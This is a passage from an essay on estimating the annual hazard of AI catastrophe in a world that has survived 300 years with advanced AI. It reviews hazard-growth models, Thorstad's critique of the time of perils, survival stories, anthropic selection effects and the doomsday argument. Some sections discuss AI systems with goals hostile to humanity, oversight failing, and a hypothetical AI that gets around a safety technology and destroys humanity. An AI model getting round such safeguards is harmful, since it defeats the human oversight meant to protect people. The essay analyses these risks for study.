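Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a simpler world, in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If a certain range of technology carries a hazard of 1% a year, a world that takes 50 years to advance through it has a 61% chance of surviving, and a world that takes 25 years has a 78% chance. Faster progress therefore helps any world whose technology is on course to become safe enough to keep the cumulative hazard finite. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Catastrophe is also certain if progress stops, because the hazard then stays constant.

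This argument works only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, lowering the hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while dangerous technology raises it in proportion to (1 + t)^k. If k is below 1, the cumulative hazard is finite. If people speed up only the dangerous technology, so that k exceeds 1, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and long-run survival is impossible. People who fear that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety research are worried about a similar imbalance.

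Neither case explains why technology should become safe in the first place. The main model therefore adds a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, x is the share of that maximum they do consume, and δ̄ sets the overall scale. New technology adds danger unless people respond, because α is above zero. But β is larger than α, so a society can reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further gains on safety.

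While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner starts to cut the hazard. Whether the cuts come fast enough to make lasting survival possible depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and the world may survive indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls as 1/t and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

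Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with γ at 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics, and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year from all human causes. In this simulation, civilization has about a 65% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The hazard rises for about 25 years and eventually declines by only 0.4% a year. Three hundred years from now it would still be about 0.05%, half its present level, so a world that relied on growing wealth alone would still be in its time of perils.

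These results also assume that the planner responds optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make faster progress more dangerous. They also consider risks that come from developing new technology rather than from having it. If each development carries the same risk at any speed, as in Jones's roulette model, going faster does not change the total risk. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, concluded from the paper that risk "is outrun". But a passage it quotes makes an exception for cases where risk rises more than proportionately with the rate of experimentation, in which faster growth increases the risk from developing new technology.

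### When to take a dangerous step

People may be able to choose when to enter the dangerous period. Bostrom describes a minimal model by Binder (2021) that compares the one-time risk of deploying superintelligence with the background risk of waiting. In the model, an aligned superintelligence makes humanity permanently safe and an unaligned one destroys it. Let λ be the annual background hazard and p the chance that a superintelligence deployed now would be aligned. Humanity's overall chance of reaching permanent safety is the probability of surviving until deployment, given by the survival function, multiplied by p.

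Waiting another year reduces the first factor by the proportion λ but raises the second, because safety research makes progress. People should therefore wait as long as

(annual increase in p) / p > λ

and deploy when the two sides are equal. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and research reduces the step risk by 10% a year, the best time to deploy is when the step risk has fallen to about 1%.

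Binder's condition also corrects a rule in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, which guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this risk by one percentage point. It concludes that people should wait unless a year's delay adds more than about 1% to the other risks. Under Binder's condition, the threshold starts at 2%, because a background catastrophe removes only the chance of success, p, which starts at 50%, and one percentage point is 2% of 50%.

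Not everyone faces the same background hazard. A government that expects to lose a war might put its own annual risk of destruction at, say, 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, it would deploy at a step risk of about 9%. Safety research could then increase the danger to humanity if it made superintelligence safe enough for that government to deploy but still much too risky for everyone else. Bostrom's own model is based on the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes they have about a 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes each year, so at the same rate of progress they would gain from deployment at a step risk of about 19%.

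If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, deploying superintelligence eventually is always better than never deploying it, however dangerous deployment is, because waiting forever means certain extinction. This matters for a world that has had dangerous AI for 300 years without building superintelligence, because deployment is still ahead of it.

### What a real fall in hazard adds

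If 1,000 worlds all start with an annual hazard of 1% that falls by 2% a year, about 607 of them will reach year 300, each with a hazard of 0.0025%. The hazard of each surviving world will have fallen by a factor of 400, whereas survivor selection would have lowered only the average hazard among the survivors.

The two kinds of decline can also differ in whether they leave a world any chance of surviving forever. The hazards in the table's 1/t column are exactly the estimates of an observer who believes that the hazard is constant and has a gamma prior for it with a = 0.5 and b = 50. She becomes more optimistic with every safe year, but she never gives her world any chance of surviving forever, because she gives no credence to a hazard of exactly zero. A world whose hazard falls by 2% a year has a 61% chance, from the start, of surviving forever, although its hazard never reaches zero.

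Survivors will not know which kind of world they are in. Suppose an observer begins with even odds that her world's annual hazard will stay at 1% or will start at 1% and shrink by 2% of its value each year. After 300 safe years, she is 92% confident that it has been shrinking, since such worlds are about 12 times as likely to survive that long. But she should still estimate the hazard in year 301 at about 0.08%, more than 30 times what she would estimate if she were certain it had been shrinking. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the 8% chance that the hazard is still 1%.

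## The view that the danger can persist or return

The observer at the end of the last example is 92% confident that her world has been getting safer, but she has no idea why. On the third view of year 301, she needs to know, because people in her world keep building new AI systems, and most of her 300-year safety record comes from systems that nobody uses any more. Unless something reduced the danger and still keeps it low, the next system could be as dangerous as the first, or more so.

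### Why new technology should raise the risk

This view comes mainly from Thorstad's case against the time of perils, although he wrote about the present world and all existential risks. People who think the risk is high today usually blame technology, which has given humans an unprecedented power to destroy themselves. But future technology will probably be far more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk will probably rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain how people will learn to manage new dangers faster than they create them.

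Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is "probably false". *High risk, low reward*, his later version for a philosophy journal, makes the weaker claim that the usual arguments for the hypothesis are inconclusive. That claim is easier to defend, because finding flaws in three arguments does not rule out a better one.

Both versions assume a 20% risk per century, or about 0.22% a year, and examine when reducing it would be astronomically valuable. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life at their present value. If the risk drops only to 1% per century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century at either level of later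 risk. Thorstad's opponents therefore need the risk to fall soon, and by a factor of about 2,000.

A smaller fall in the hazard is enough if the question is only whether year 301 is fairly safe. A hazard of 0.22% a year has to fall by a factor of about 22 to reach 0.01%, and something still has to cause that fall.

### The causes Thorstad considered

Sagan thought the danger came from people becoming powerful without becoming wise, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will mature, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so much or how it would reduce the risk. Unity might help, he suggests, because a nation that cares only about its own citizens undervalues the survival of everyone else. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a single world government would serve at most 20 times as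 many people as any of theirs does. Governments might also become more patient, and some countries have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, but voters would probably reject a government that was far more patient than they were.

The factor of 20 measures how much more a united world would care about the risk, not how far the risk would fall. If nations fail to act mainly because each is waiting for the others, ending the stand-off might reduce the risk by much more than a factor of 20. One reader of an online version pointed out that engineers routinely cut failure rates by factors of thousands, as they have with aircraft. That is a fair reason not to dismiss a 2,000-fold fall as incredible in itself. But aircraft engineers can study crashes and improve their designs, and nobody could do the same after an AI catastrophe.

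Thorstad takes growing wealth more seriously, and considers Aschenbrenner's original model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, among the best arguments for a time of perils. His main objection is that consumption drives the risk in that model, while the people most worried about existential risk are worried about technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create risks. A system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also be used to send them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing one would be a bad idea. Nielsen (2025) similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment research, however well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Thorstad also doubts that societies would spend as wisely as the model assumes, because each country would rather leave the expense to others, and politicians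 facing an election soon have little reason to pay for benefits centuries away.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers part of the main objection. But the hazard declines slowly in their simulation, taking nearly 800 years to fall 22-fold and about 1,900 years to fall 2,000-fold.

Like Sandberg, Thorstad thinks that settling other planets would protect people much better from asteroids than from AI. He adds that natural risks make up so little of Ord's one-in-six total that removing them all would lower it only from 16.67% to about 16.66%. A civilization spread over many light years might have years of warning before a catastrophe reached its distant parts, but he expects spreading that far to take many millennia. Readers replied that settlements could multiply quickly and that a sealed Martian colony would be hard to infect with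 an engineered disease.

### Is a lasting fall a strange thing to expect?

In the online discussion, Thorstad added that a time of perils would require the risk to rise sharply, soon fall to almost nothing, and then stay there forever, which would be an odd pattern for any quantity. He suggested that without a positive argument for it, this pattern might deserve a probability of less than one in a million.

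A reader objected that all the alternatives are odd too. If we accept that the risk has jumped from low to high, it is not obvious that it should stay high instead of falling back. Another reader answered that many other histories are possible, including a steady rise, a regular oscillation and a random walk, and that many of them leave the risk high. The first reader conceded that leaving out oscillation had been a large mistake, but still thought that Thorstad's odds were much too long. Both said they could not settle the matter without looking at particular technologies.

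The online reference entry *time of perils* lists several possible causes of lasting safety, including settlements in space, protection by aligned AI, and the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that advanced technology would make policies stable, so that the same AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. In a passage quoted by the research group Rethink Priorities, Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%. He argues that even at 50%, civilization's life expectancy would be nearly as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if success were certain.

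This is a strong reply to Thorstad's claim about the value of reducing risk, but it gives much less reason to think that year 301 is safe. Suppose an observer initially thinks the world is equally likely to be robust, with a hazard of 0.0001% a year, or fragile, with a hazard of 0.2% (both figures are invented). After 300 safe years, she can expect civilization to last another 650,000 years on average, but her estimate of the hazard in year 301 is still 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400. The expected lifetime is long because the world may be robust, while nearly all of the risk in year 301 comes from the possibility that it is fragile. She can consistently believe that civilization will probably last a very long time and that the coming year is not especially safe.

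### Whether AI could end the danger

Thorstad does not examine the cause that matters most here, which is that AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He acknowledges this possibility in a footnote to *High risk, low reward* but says the question is too difficult to address in one paper. His argument therefore does not show that a world with aligned superintelligence would remain dangerous.

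One of his readers argued, much as Bostrom does, that a first superintelligence that spared humanity could use its head start to hold off any later one. Another reader doubted that this protection would last, because an AI would have to be exceptionally well aligned to keep human values for millions of years and might have to coordinate with AIs in distant colonies that had different values.

Rethink Priorities listed 18 premises that may be needed to argue that aligned AI would end the danger and that reducing the risk is therefore overwhelmingly important. Two of them are that aligned AI can solve the other existential risks and that it will keep them solved indefinitely. But aligned AI might make people richer without making them safer, or speed up dangerous work in fields such as bioengineering. Humanity might also survive this period with its help but not survive a later one. The group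 suggests that the probability that the whole argument holds may be below 1%. The argument also includes contested moral premises and assumptions about whether the future will be good, so this figure is not the chance that AI makes the world safer.

Nielsen thinks that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence provides, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI ever escapes control. Alignment alone would not remove that danger, because an aligned AI might help whoever was using it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 groups could each use AI to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so in a given year. The total hazard is 0.1% a year. If AI becomes cheap enough for a million such groups to have this power, the hazard rises to about 9.5%, even though the systems are no less aligned and the groups no more malicious.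 A safe record from years when few people had access would therefore be very weak evidence about the risk once many people had it.

### Four ways to have survived

Most writers on AI risk describe how humanity could be destroyed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead ask how it could survive for the next few thousand years, and find four main ways:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
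- In a cultural plateau, people ban the research that would make it so powerful.
- Under alignment, extremely powerful AI exists but has no goal that destroying humanity would serve.
- Under oversight, some powerful AI systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Their definition of survival is looser than the absence of an AI catastrophe. They count a world as surviving even if AI has political control, as long as it leaves people free to run their own lives.

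A technical plateau would be most secure if a law of nature caused it, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such a law exists. Superintelligence may not be necessary for a catastrophe, because millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. They also point out that many reasons for expecting a plateau, such as a shortage of training data, are more relevant to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years. Such a barrier would stop limiting AI once somebody found another method.

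A ban could last for thousands of years only if nobody had enough reason to break or abandon it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that any line between permitted and forbidden AI would be fuzzy, and that every country would be tempted to cross it before its rivals did. They also argue that the more people came to depend on AI, the harder it would become to stop developing it. A serious accident might persuade governments to agree on a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but none of their examples has restrained a technology for anything like a thousand years. A long safe record could also weaken a ban, because people who have never seen an accident have less reason to accept the sacrifices it requires.

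They describe a related case in which successful safety work makes a later catastrophe more likely. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development. By 2040, AI companies have built a system that can get around the technology, and that system destroys humanity. Someone looking at the record in 2039 would have seen no disasters and a safeguard that worked.

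Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI indifference to humanity would not be stable, even if alignment requires only indifference and not love. If a powerful AI left for space, the companies that built it would build another that they could use. AI systems and people would also compete for scarce resources and control. Friendlier outcomes are possible if AI systems have little use for what people need, or if people treat them as partners.

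People who hold this view are especially doubtful about oversight. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a switch that might not work, and small risks add up over thousands of years. Better AI could help to make AI safer, but there is no reason to expect safety and danger to advance at the same speed. New capabilities would sometimes arrive before anyone knew how to control them, and if this happened often enough, it could destroy humanity even if safety were ahead most of the time. Developers are also always tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power, and if today's systems are safe, they will build stronger ones.

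Some of this pessimism depends on the assumption that AI capabilities keep growing without limit. If they eventually level off, safety research could catch up, and oversight might then become stable. Cappelen and colleagues give no annual hazards, and we cannot tell from their arguments whether oversight fails once in a hundred years or once in a hundred thousand.

### How the reason for survival sets the hazard

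Suppose an observer considers the four stories equally likely and assigns each a constant annual hazard. These hazards are invented for illustration. The hazard for a ban is the chance that the ban breaks down and a catastrophe follows.

| Reason for survival | Annual hazard | Credence at the start | Credence after 200 safe years | Share of the risk in year 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0 | 25% | 40% | 0 |
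| Ban | 0.5% | 25% | 15% | 56% |
| Alignment | 0.01% | 25% | 40% | 3% |
| Oversight | 1% | 25% | 5% | 41% |

Her average hazard starts at 0.38% and, by the same updating as before, falls to about 0.13% after 200 safe years. She now thinks there is only a 20% chance that her world relies on a ban or oversight, but those two possibilities account for 97% of the remaining risk.

Finding out why her world has survived would therefore help her much more than waiting. Another safe century would lower her estimate from 0.13% to about 0.08%. Learning that the science had hit a permanent barrier would lower it to zero, and learning that only oversight was protecting her world would raise it to 1%.

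The result is sensitive to the hazard she assigns to alignment, and 0.01% is lower than Cappelen and colleagues' doubts would suggest. If alignment has the same 0.5% hazard as a ban, her estimate after 200 safe years is about 0.27%.

The 200 safe years are also evidence about different things in each of the four stories. Under a technical plateau or a successful ban, nobody has been exposed to the dangerous AI, so the safe years may show that the barrier or the ban is durable, but not how dangerous the AI would be. If the ban collapses in year 201 and people fall back on untested oversight, the observer should use the 1% she would have given oversight at the start, which is nearly eight times her average.

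### Dangerous capabilities that keep arriving

A world that has really been exposed to the danger for centuries may still have faced only a few serious tests. In the online discussion, Thorstad distinguished a risk that falls permanently from one that falls but rises again from time to time. He saw no reason to think that today's destructive technologies, or the reckless leaders who control them, will be the last.

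Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new dangerous capability appears every 50 years on average, at unpredictable times, and that each one has a 5% chance of causing an AI catastrophe soon after it appears. The average risk is then 0.1% a year, so this world has a 74% chance of going 300 years without a catastrophe, compared with 100% for a perfectly safe world. An observer who initially thought the two worlds equally likely would still give the dangerous one a 43% probability after 300 safe years, and 27% after 1,000.

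The record is so uninformative because 300 years contain only about six new capabilities. Three hundred safe years rule out a steady hazard above 1% a year, but by the same test, six safe capabilities rule out only a risk above about 39% for each. Three centuries of safety are therefore compatible with a one-in-three chance of catastrophe at the next major breakthrough.

As with a step risk, the average is a poor guide to any particular year. The hazard is close to zero in most years but 5%, or 50 times the average, in a year when a new capability arrives. If the inhabitants can see a breakthrough coming, they should base that year's estimate on it rather than on the quiet decades before.

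Such a world might still survive. If each capability were half as dangerous as the one before, starting at 5%, the world would have about a 90% chance of surviving all of them. The supply of dangerous capabilities might also run out, which one of Thorstad's readers thought likely if few are left to discover. If there were only ten, each with a 5% risk, the world would have a 60% chance of surviving them all and would then be safe from this source. But the inhabitants would need some reason to believe that few capabilities remained, and a long gap since the last discovery is weak evidence of that. Even if new capabilities keep coming every 50 years on average, there is a 37% chance of a gap of at least 50 years.

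### When past years count

Past safe years are evidence about next year's risk only to the extent that the AI systems, the incentives of the people who control them, and the safeguards remain comparable. The moderate observer from the earlier gamma example started with an estimate of 1% a year and lowered it to 0.25% after 300 safe years, counting every year equally. If today's systems have existed for only 20 years, and she thinks the older ones were too different to be informative, her estimate should be 0.83%.

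She would go too far if she always ignored the older years. A world that has replaced its AI systems 15 times without a catastrophe has shown some ability to manage such changes, and that ability may carry over to the next one. But she should then count 15 replacements rather than 300 years, and ask whether the sixteenth resembles the earlier ones. It probably does if the new system is a slightly faster version of a familiar one, but probably not if it is the first that can improve itself without human help.

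Incentives can change while the technology stays the same. A government that has obeyed a ban for 200 years may abandon it when it expects to lose a war. Safeguards can also weaken without anyone deciding to remove them, as inspectors retire and budgets shrink because nothing seems to go wrong. In that case the early years were safer than the later ones, and giving every year equal weight makes year 301 look safer than it is.

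## Whether survivors can count their own survival as evidence

Suppose the AI systems, incentives and safeguards have stayed much the same for all 300 years, so that every safe year is relevant to the next. A survivor may still doubt that she can learn anything from those years. If AI had killed everyone in year 120, nobody would have been alive in year 301 to look back. People who look back always find that they have survived, however dangerous their world is, so perhaps their survival is not evidence about the danger.

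Her worry is about an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can observe the record. Philosophers and physicists have argued for about twenty years over whether it distorts estimates of catastrophic risk.

### The objection in formal terms

Suppose the observer from the earlier example, who gave even odds to two invented annual hazards, 1% and 0.01%, has survived to year 301. Three hundred safe years are about 20 times as probable (the likelihood ratio) under the lower hazard as under the higher one. Ordinary updating lowers her credence in the higher hazard from 50% to 4.8%, and her estimate of the hazard in year 301 from 0.505% to 0.058%.

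An objector would say that she has used the wrong probabilities. Only a survivor can do this calculation, so she should ask how probable survival is, given that anyone is there to look:

P(survived | someone is there to look, hazard of 1%) = 1

P(survived | someone is there to look, hazard of 0.01%) = 1

The likelihood ratio is now one, so her odds stay even and her estimate for year 301 stays at 0.505%, nearly nine times the other estimate.

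Neither calculation contains a mistake, but they take different things for granted. The objector treats the presence of someone in year 301 as background knowledge, even though that presence is about 20 times more probable under the lower hazard. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) makes a similar point about the origin of life. Nobody could observe a lifeless world, which explains why we do not find ourselves in one, but not why a world with life exists.

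The objection is also weaker for AI than for asteroids, because an AI catastrophe need not kill everyone. People who had permanently lost control of their future could still be alive in year 301, and they might well know what had happened. Suppose that half of all AI catastrophes would leave such survivors. Then, if anyone is alive in year 301, the chance that they find no catastrophe in the record is 9% under the higher hazard and 98.5% under the lower. So even if we count only the cases in which someone is alive to look, as the objection requires, a safe record would favour the lower hazard by more than 10 to 1.

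### Planet-destroying events and the age of the Earth

Physicists faced this problem when people worried that particle colliders might destroy the planet. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that this gives a false sense of security. Our survival doesn't rule out a cosmic disaster that sterilizes a typical region of space every 10,000 years, they wrote, because our planet might have been extremely lucky.

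For most kinds of disaster, they suggested looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years. This method does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself, because it would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them.

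Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how often sterilizing events occur. If such events were frequent, they argued, nearly all intelligent observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier, before a disaster reached their region. They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by the chance that a region would remain unharmed until then, and used the result to calculate how likely an observer would be to live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. That chance would be below 5% if disasters came more often than once in 2.5 billion years on average, and below 0.1% if they came more often than once in 1.1 billion years. They concluded that such events happen at most about once in a billion years.

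The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent replied, in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, that this does not follow from their own assumptions. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time does not depend on when it formed. With one disaster every billion years on average, any planet has about a 1% chance of lasting 4.6 billion years. Frequent disasters would make observers rarer but no more likely to live on planets that formed early, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence about the rate.

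The calculation would be valid only if the same disasters also prevented planets from forming. Kent considered this implausible as a general assumption, since an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. Vacuum decay probably meets the condition, because it would leave nowhere for a planet to form. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom say their limit does not generally apply to disasters that become possible only with new technology, so it would not apply to AI.

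### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) considers disasters that people sometimes survive. It builds on a model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007). Suppose that a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving if it does. There is then a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that humans survive. If humans are still alive afterward, the chance that there was an eruption is 5 in 55, or one in 11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate, on average, from the geological record.

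Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the events that nobody could find in their own past. For example, we could never discover the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, however common such asteroids are. The less survivable a disaster is, the more the historical record understates its frequency. For a disaster that nobody could survive, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

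A world with advanced AI would face the same difficulty in counting its near misses, because worlds that had many near misses are less likely to have survivors who can count them. If this effect, called the anthropic shadow, makes the count too low, the risk in year 301 is higher than it appears.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that survivors can count their own survival as evidence. He agrees that if we already knew the true rate of eruptions, we should expect survivors to have seen fewer than that rate suggests. But survivors do not know the rate, and they have two pieces of evidence about it: the number of eruptions and the fact that none was fatal. The second is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and the 5.5-fold correction leaves it out.

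A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a geologist knows that humans have survived eleven periods of a million years, and that they have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. She compares an eruption rate of one in two per period with a rate of one in 11. Humans had a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven periods at the higher rate and a 39% chance at the lower, so their survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. She then learns that there was only one eruption. Among survivors, this is about four times as likely at the higher rate, so her odds fall to about 72 to 1 in favour of the lower. One head in eleven coin tosses would give exactly the same odds between the same two chances of heads, so the record is a fair guide to the rate.

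Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars to show that it makes no difference whether the observer's own life depended on the outcome. A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's, so Jill could have discovered that the Earth was dead. Both know that there were no fatal eruptions and how many nonfatal ones there were. They have the same evidence about volcanoes, so they should give the same estimate, even though Jack could never have found that a fatal eruption had occurred.

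His example of survivorship bias shows when a selection effect matters. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their survival is hardly evidence for the diet, since he would have found such people even if it were unhealthy. If he instead randomly picks ten young people who eat the diet and all of them reach 100, their survival is excellent evidence for it. Choosing a world with advanced AI in year 1 and waiting is like picking the young people, while searching many worlds for one that has lasted 300 years is like seeking out the centenarians. The question is hard because a world's own inhabitants did neither, but the comparison with Jill suggests that they should reason as if someone had chosen their world at the start.

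Two online essays reach the same conclusion with different arguments. *Against Anthropic Shadow* replaces extinction with a harmless event that permanently turns the sky green, to show that the statistics do not depend on anyone dying. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* compares worlds that had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction during the Cold War with worlds that had a 90% chance. If an observer starts with even odds between the two types and finds herself alive after the Cold War, her odds become 90 to 1 in favour of the safer type.

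### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

Natural disasters provide a test with a much longer record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate limits on the natural risk of extinction from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so they treat a risk that high as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that. Applying the same one-in-ten threshold to the roughly two million years of the genus *Homo* gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 a year.

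They then ask whether an observation selection effect could have made these limits too low. Early humans could not date fossils, so perhaps only a species that has already survived a long time can study its own record. They model four ways a species could become a scientific observer: through a single chance event, through an event that becomes more likely over time, through a series of chance steps, or after a fixed period.

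If a single chance event is enough for observers to evolve, the limits on extinction risk change by less than a factor of two, even if that event would normally take billions of years. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that became observers would have done so early, before a disaster could destroy them. With an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year, typical observers would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000, so a long record remains strong evidence against a high risk.

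The result is very different if the time needed to become an observer is fixed. If it always took 200,000 years, every observer would find a record at least that long, and the record could not rule out any extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible because it leaves no chance of earlier development. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals, whose survival was not necessary for ours.

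Thomas thinks even the fixed period would make no difference. If we discovered that observers need 200,000 years to develop, we could infer that our ancestors had survived for that long, which would be ordinary evidence of a low risk. He objects to Tegmark and Bostrom's method for the same reason, because it takes the evolution of observers for granted. In their model, the survival of our region of space for 13.7 billion years limits vacuum decay to about once in 4.5 billion years at the 5% level. This is a tighter limit than the once in 2.5 billion years they give.

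Readers who side with Snyder-Beattie and colleagues on this point can still accept a safe record with AI at face value. In all four models, the selection effect disappears when observers develop quickly. The people who build advanced AI can already keep records and estimate risks, so no time has to pass after its invention before observers exist. However, humanity's 200,000 years of survival offer no reassurance about AI, since our ancestors never faced it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can give no similar guarantee for new risks, and they think human-caused risks are probably greater than natural ones.

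### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, a different argument from our own existence, gives a pessimistic estimate of next year's risk. It assumes we have no special reason to think we were born unusually early or late among all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more follow, we are among the very first, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

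Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, turns this into a forecast. If r people have been born so far, then on his assumptions

P(fewer than B further births) = B/(B + r)

This is Gott's rule with births in place of years. It gives a 50% chance that fewer than 100 billion people are still to be born, which would take about 700 years at the present 140 million births a year. After allowing for uncertainty about how many people have lived, Simpson puts the annual risk above 0.2% and the chance of extinction by 2100 at 13%. These figures cover every cause of extinction and depend on a constant birth rate.

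Survival still counts as evidence under the formula. Another 300 years at the present birth rate would raise r to 142 billion, and people in year 301 would calculate an annual risk about 30% lower than ours.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, show the force of the traditional doomsday argument and how it can fail. Suppose that humanity will be either short-lived or long-lived, that a long-lived humanity would have a million times as many people, and that we start with even odds. If we are a random sample of all humans, the chance of being this early in a long-lived humanity is one in a million. The probability we assign to a long future should therefore fall from 50% to about one in a million.

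The main objection is that we should also have counted our existence as evidence. A long-lived humanity contains a million times as many people, so on this view we were a million times more likely to exist in it. That factor exactly cancels the doomsday argument and returns the odds to even. Simpson replies that a universe with many observers may contain many small civilizations rather than a few large ones, so a preference for more observers does not favour a long future for ours. The precise form of his result also depends on his prior for the sizes of civilizations. Gerig and colleagues assume a universe with many civilizations and use a different prior, in which every possible fraction of long-lived ones is equally likely. In the example, our chance of a long future then falls from 50% to about 7%, which is still far higher than the one in a million implied by the doomsday argument.

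Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, rejects the argument for a different reason. He thinks that people who know an event's objective chance should normally adopt it as their credence, as they would for a coin toss, and should not revise it because the outcome would affect how many people ever live.

### Asking in advance and asking from inside

Someone alive today faces none of these difficulties when she asks how dangerous year 301 would be if the world survived for 300 years, because she is not relying on her own survival and knows that the world may fail before then. She can divide the probability that the catastrophe comes in year 301 by the probability of reaching that year. With even odds on annual hazards of 1% and 0.01%, the answer is 0.058%.

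Suppose that she writes this figure down and seals it in an envelope addressed to the people of year 301. If they have learned nothing relevant except that their world survived, should they accept it? The answer depends on how they should reason about their own existence, and there are two main rules:

- Under the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, an observer should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers who ever actually exist in some group, called the reference class.
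- Under the self-indication assumption, or SIA, she should also consider possible worlds with more observers to be more probable, because they contain more people whom she might have been.

Both rules have drawbacks. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) explain in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that SIA makes people strongly prefer any theory on which the universe is highly populated, which is known as the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. SSA depends on who belongs to the reference class, though Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class does not affect the conclusions that matter as long as the class is large enough.

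To compare the rules, we divide the history of a world with advanced AI into 300-year periods. We assume that the same number of people live in each of the first two periods if the world reaches it. For simplicity, we count a period's full population even if a catastrophe cuts it short. A woman in year 301 knows that she is at the start of the second period. She initially considered hazards of 1% and 0.01% equally likely, and her reference class is everyone who ever lives in her world. The table gives her estimate of the hazard in year 301 under three assumptions about the world after year 600. All the inputs are illustrative.

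| Method | Nobody lives after year 600 | One more period, same population | One more period, 1,000 times the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in advance | 0.058% | 0.058% | 0.058% |
| SIA | 0.058% | 0.058% | 0.058% |
| SSA | 0.058% | 0.078% | 0.61% |
| Taking survival for granted | 0.505% | 0.505% | 0.505% |

SIA always gives the figure in the envelope. SSA gives the same figure if nobody lives after year 600, but a higher one if a later population is possible. This is because a safe world will probably have that later population, which makes a person picked at random from everyone in that world less likely to live in the second period.

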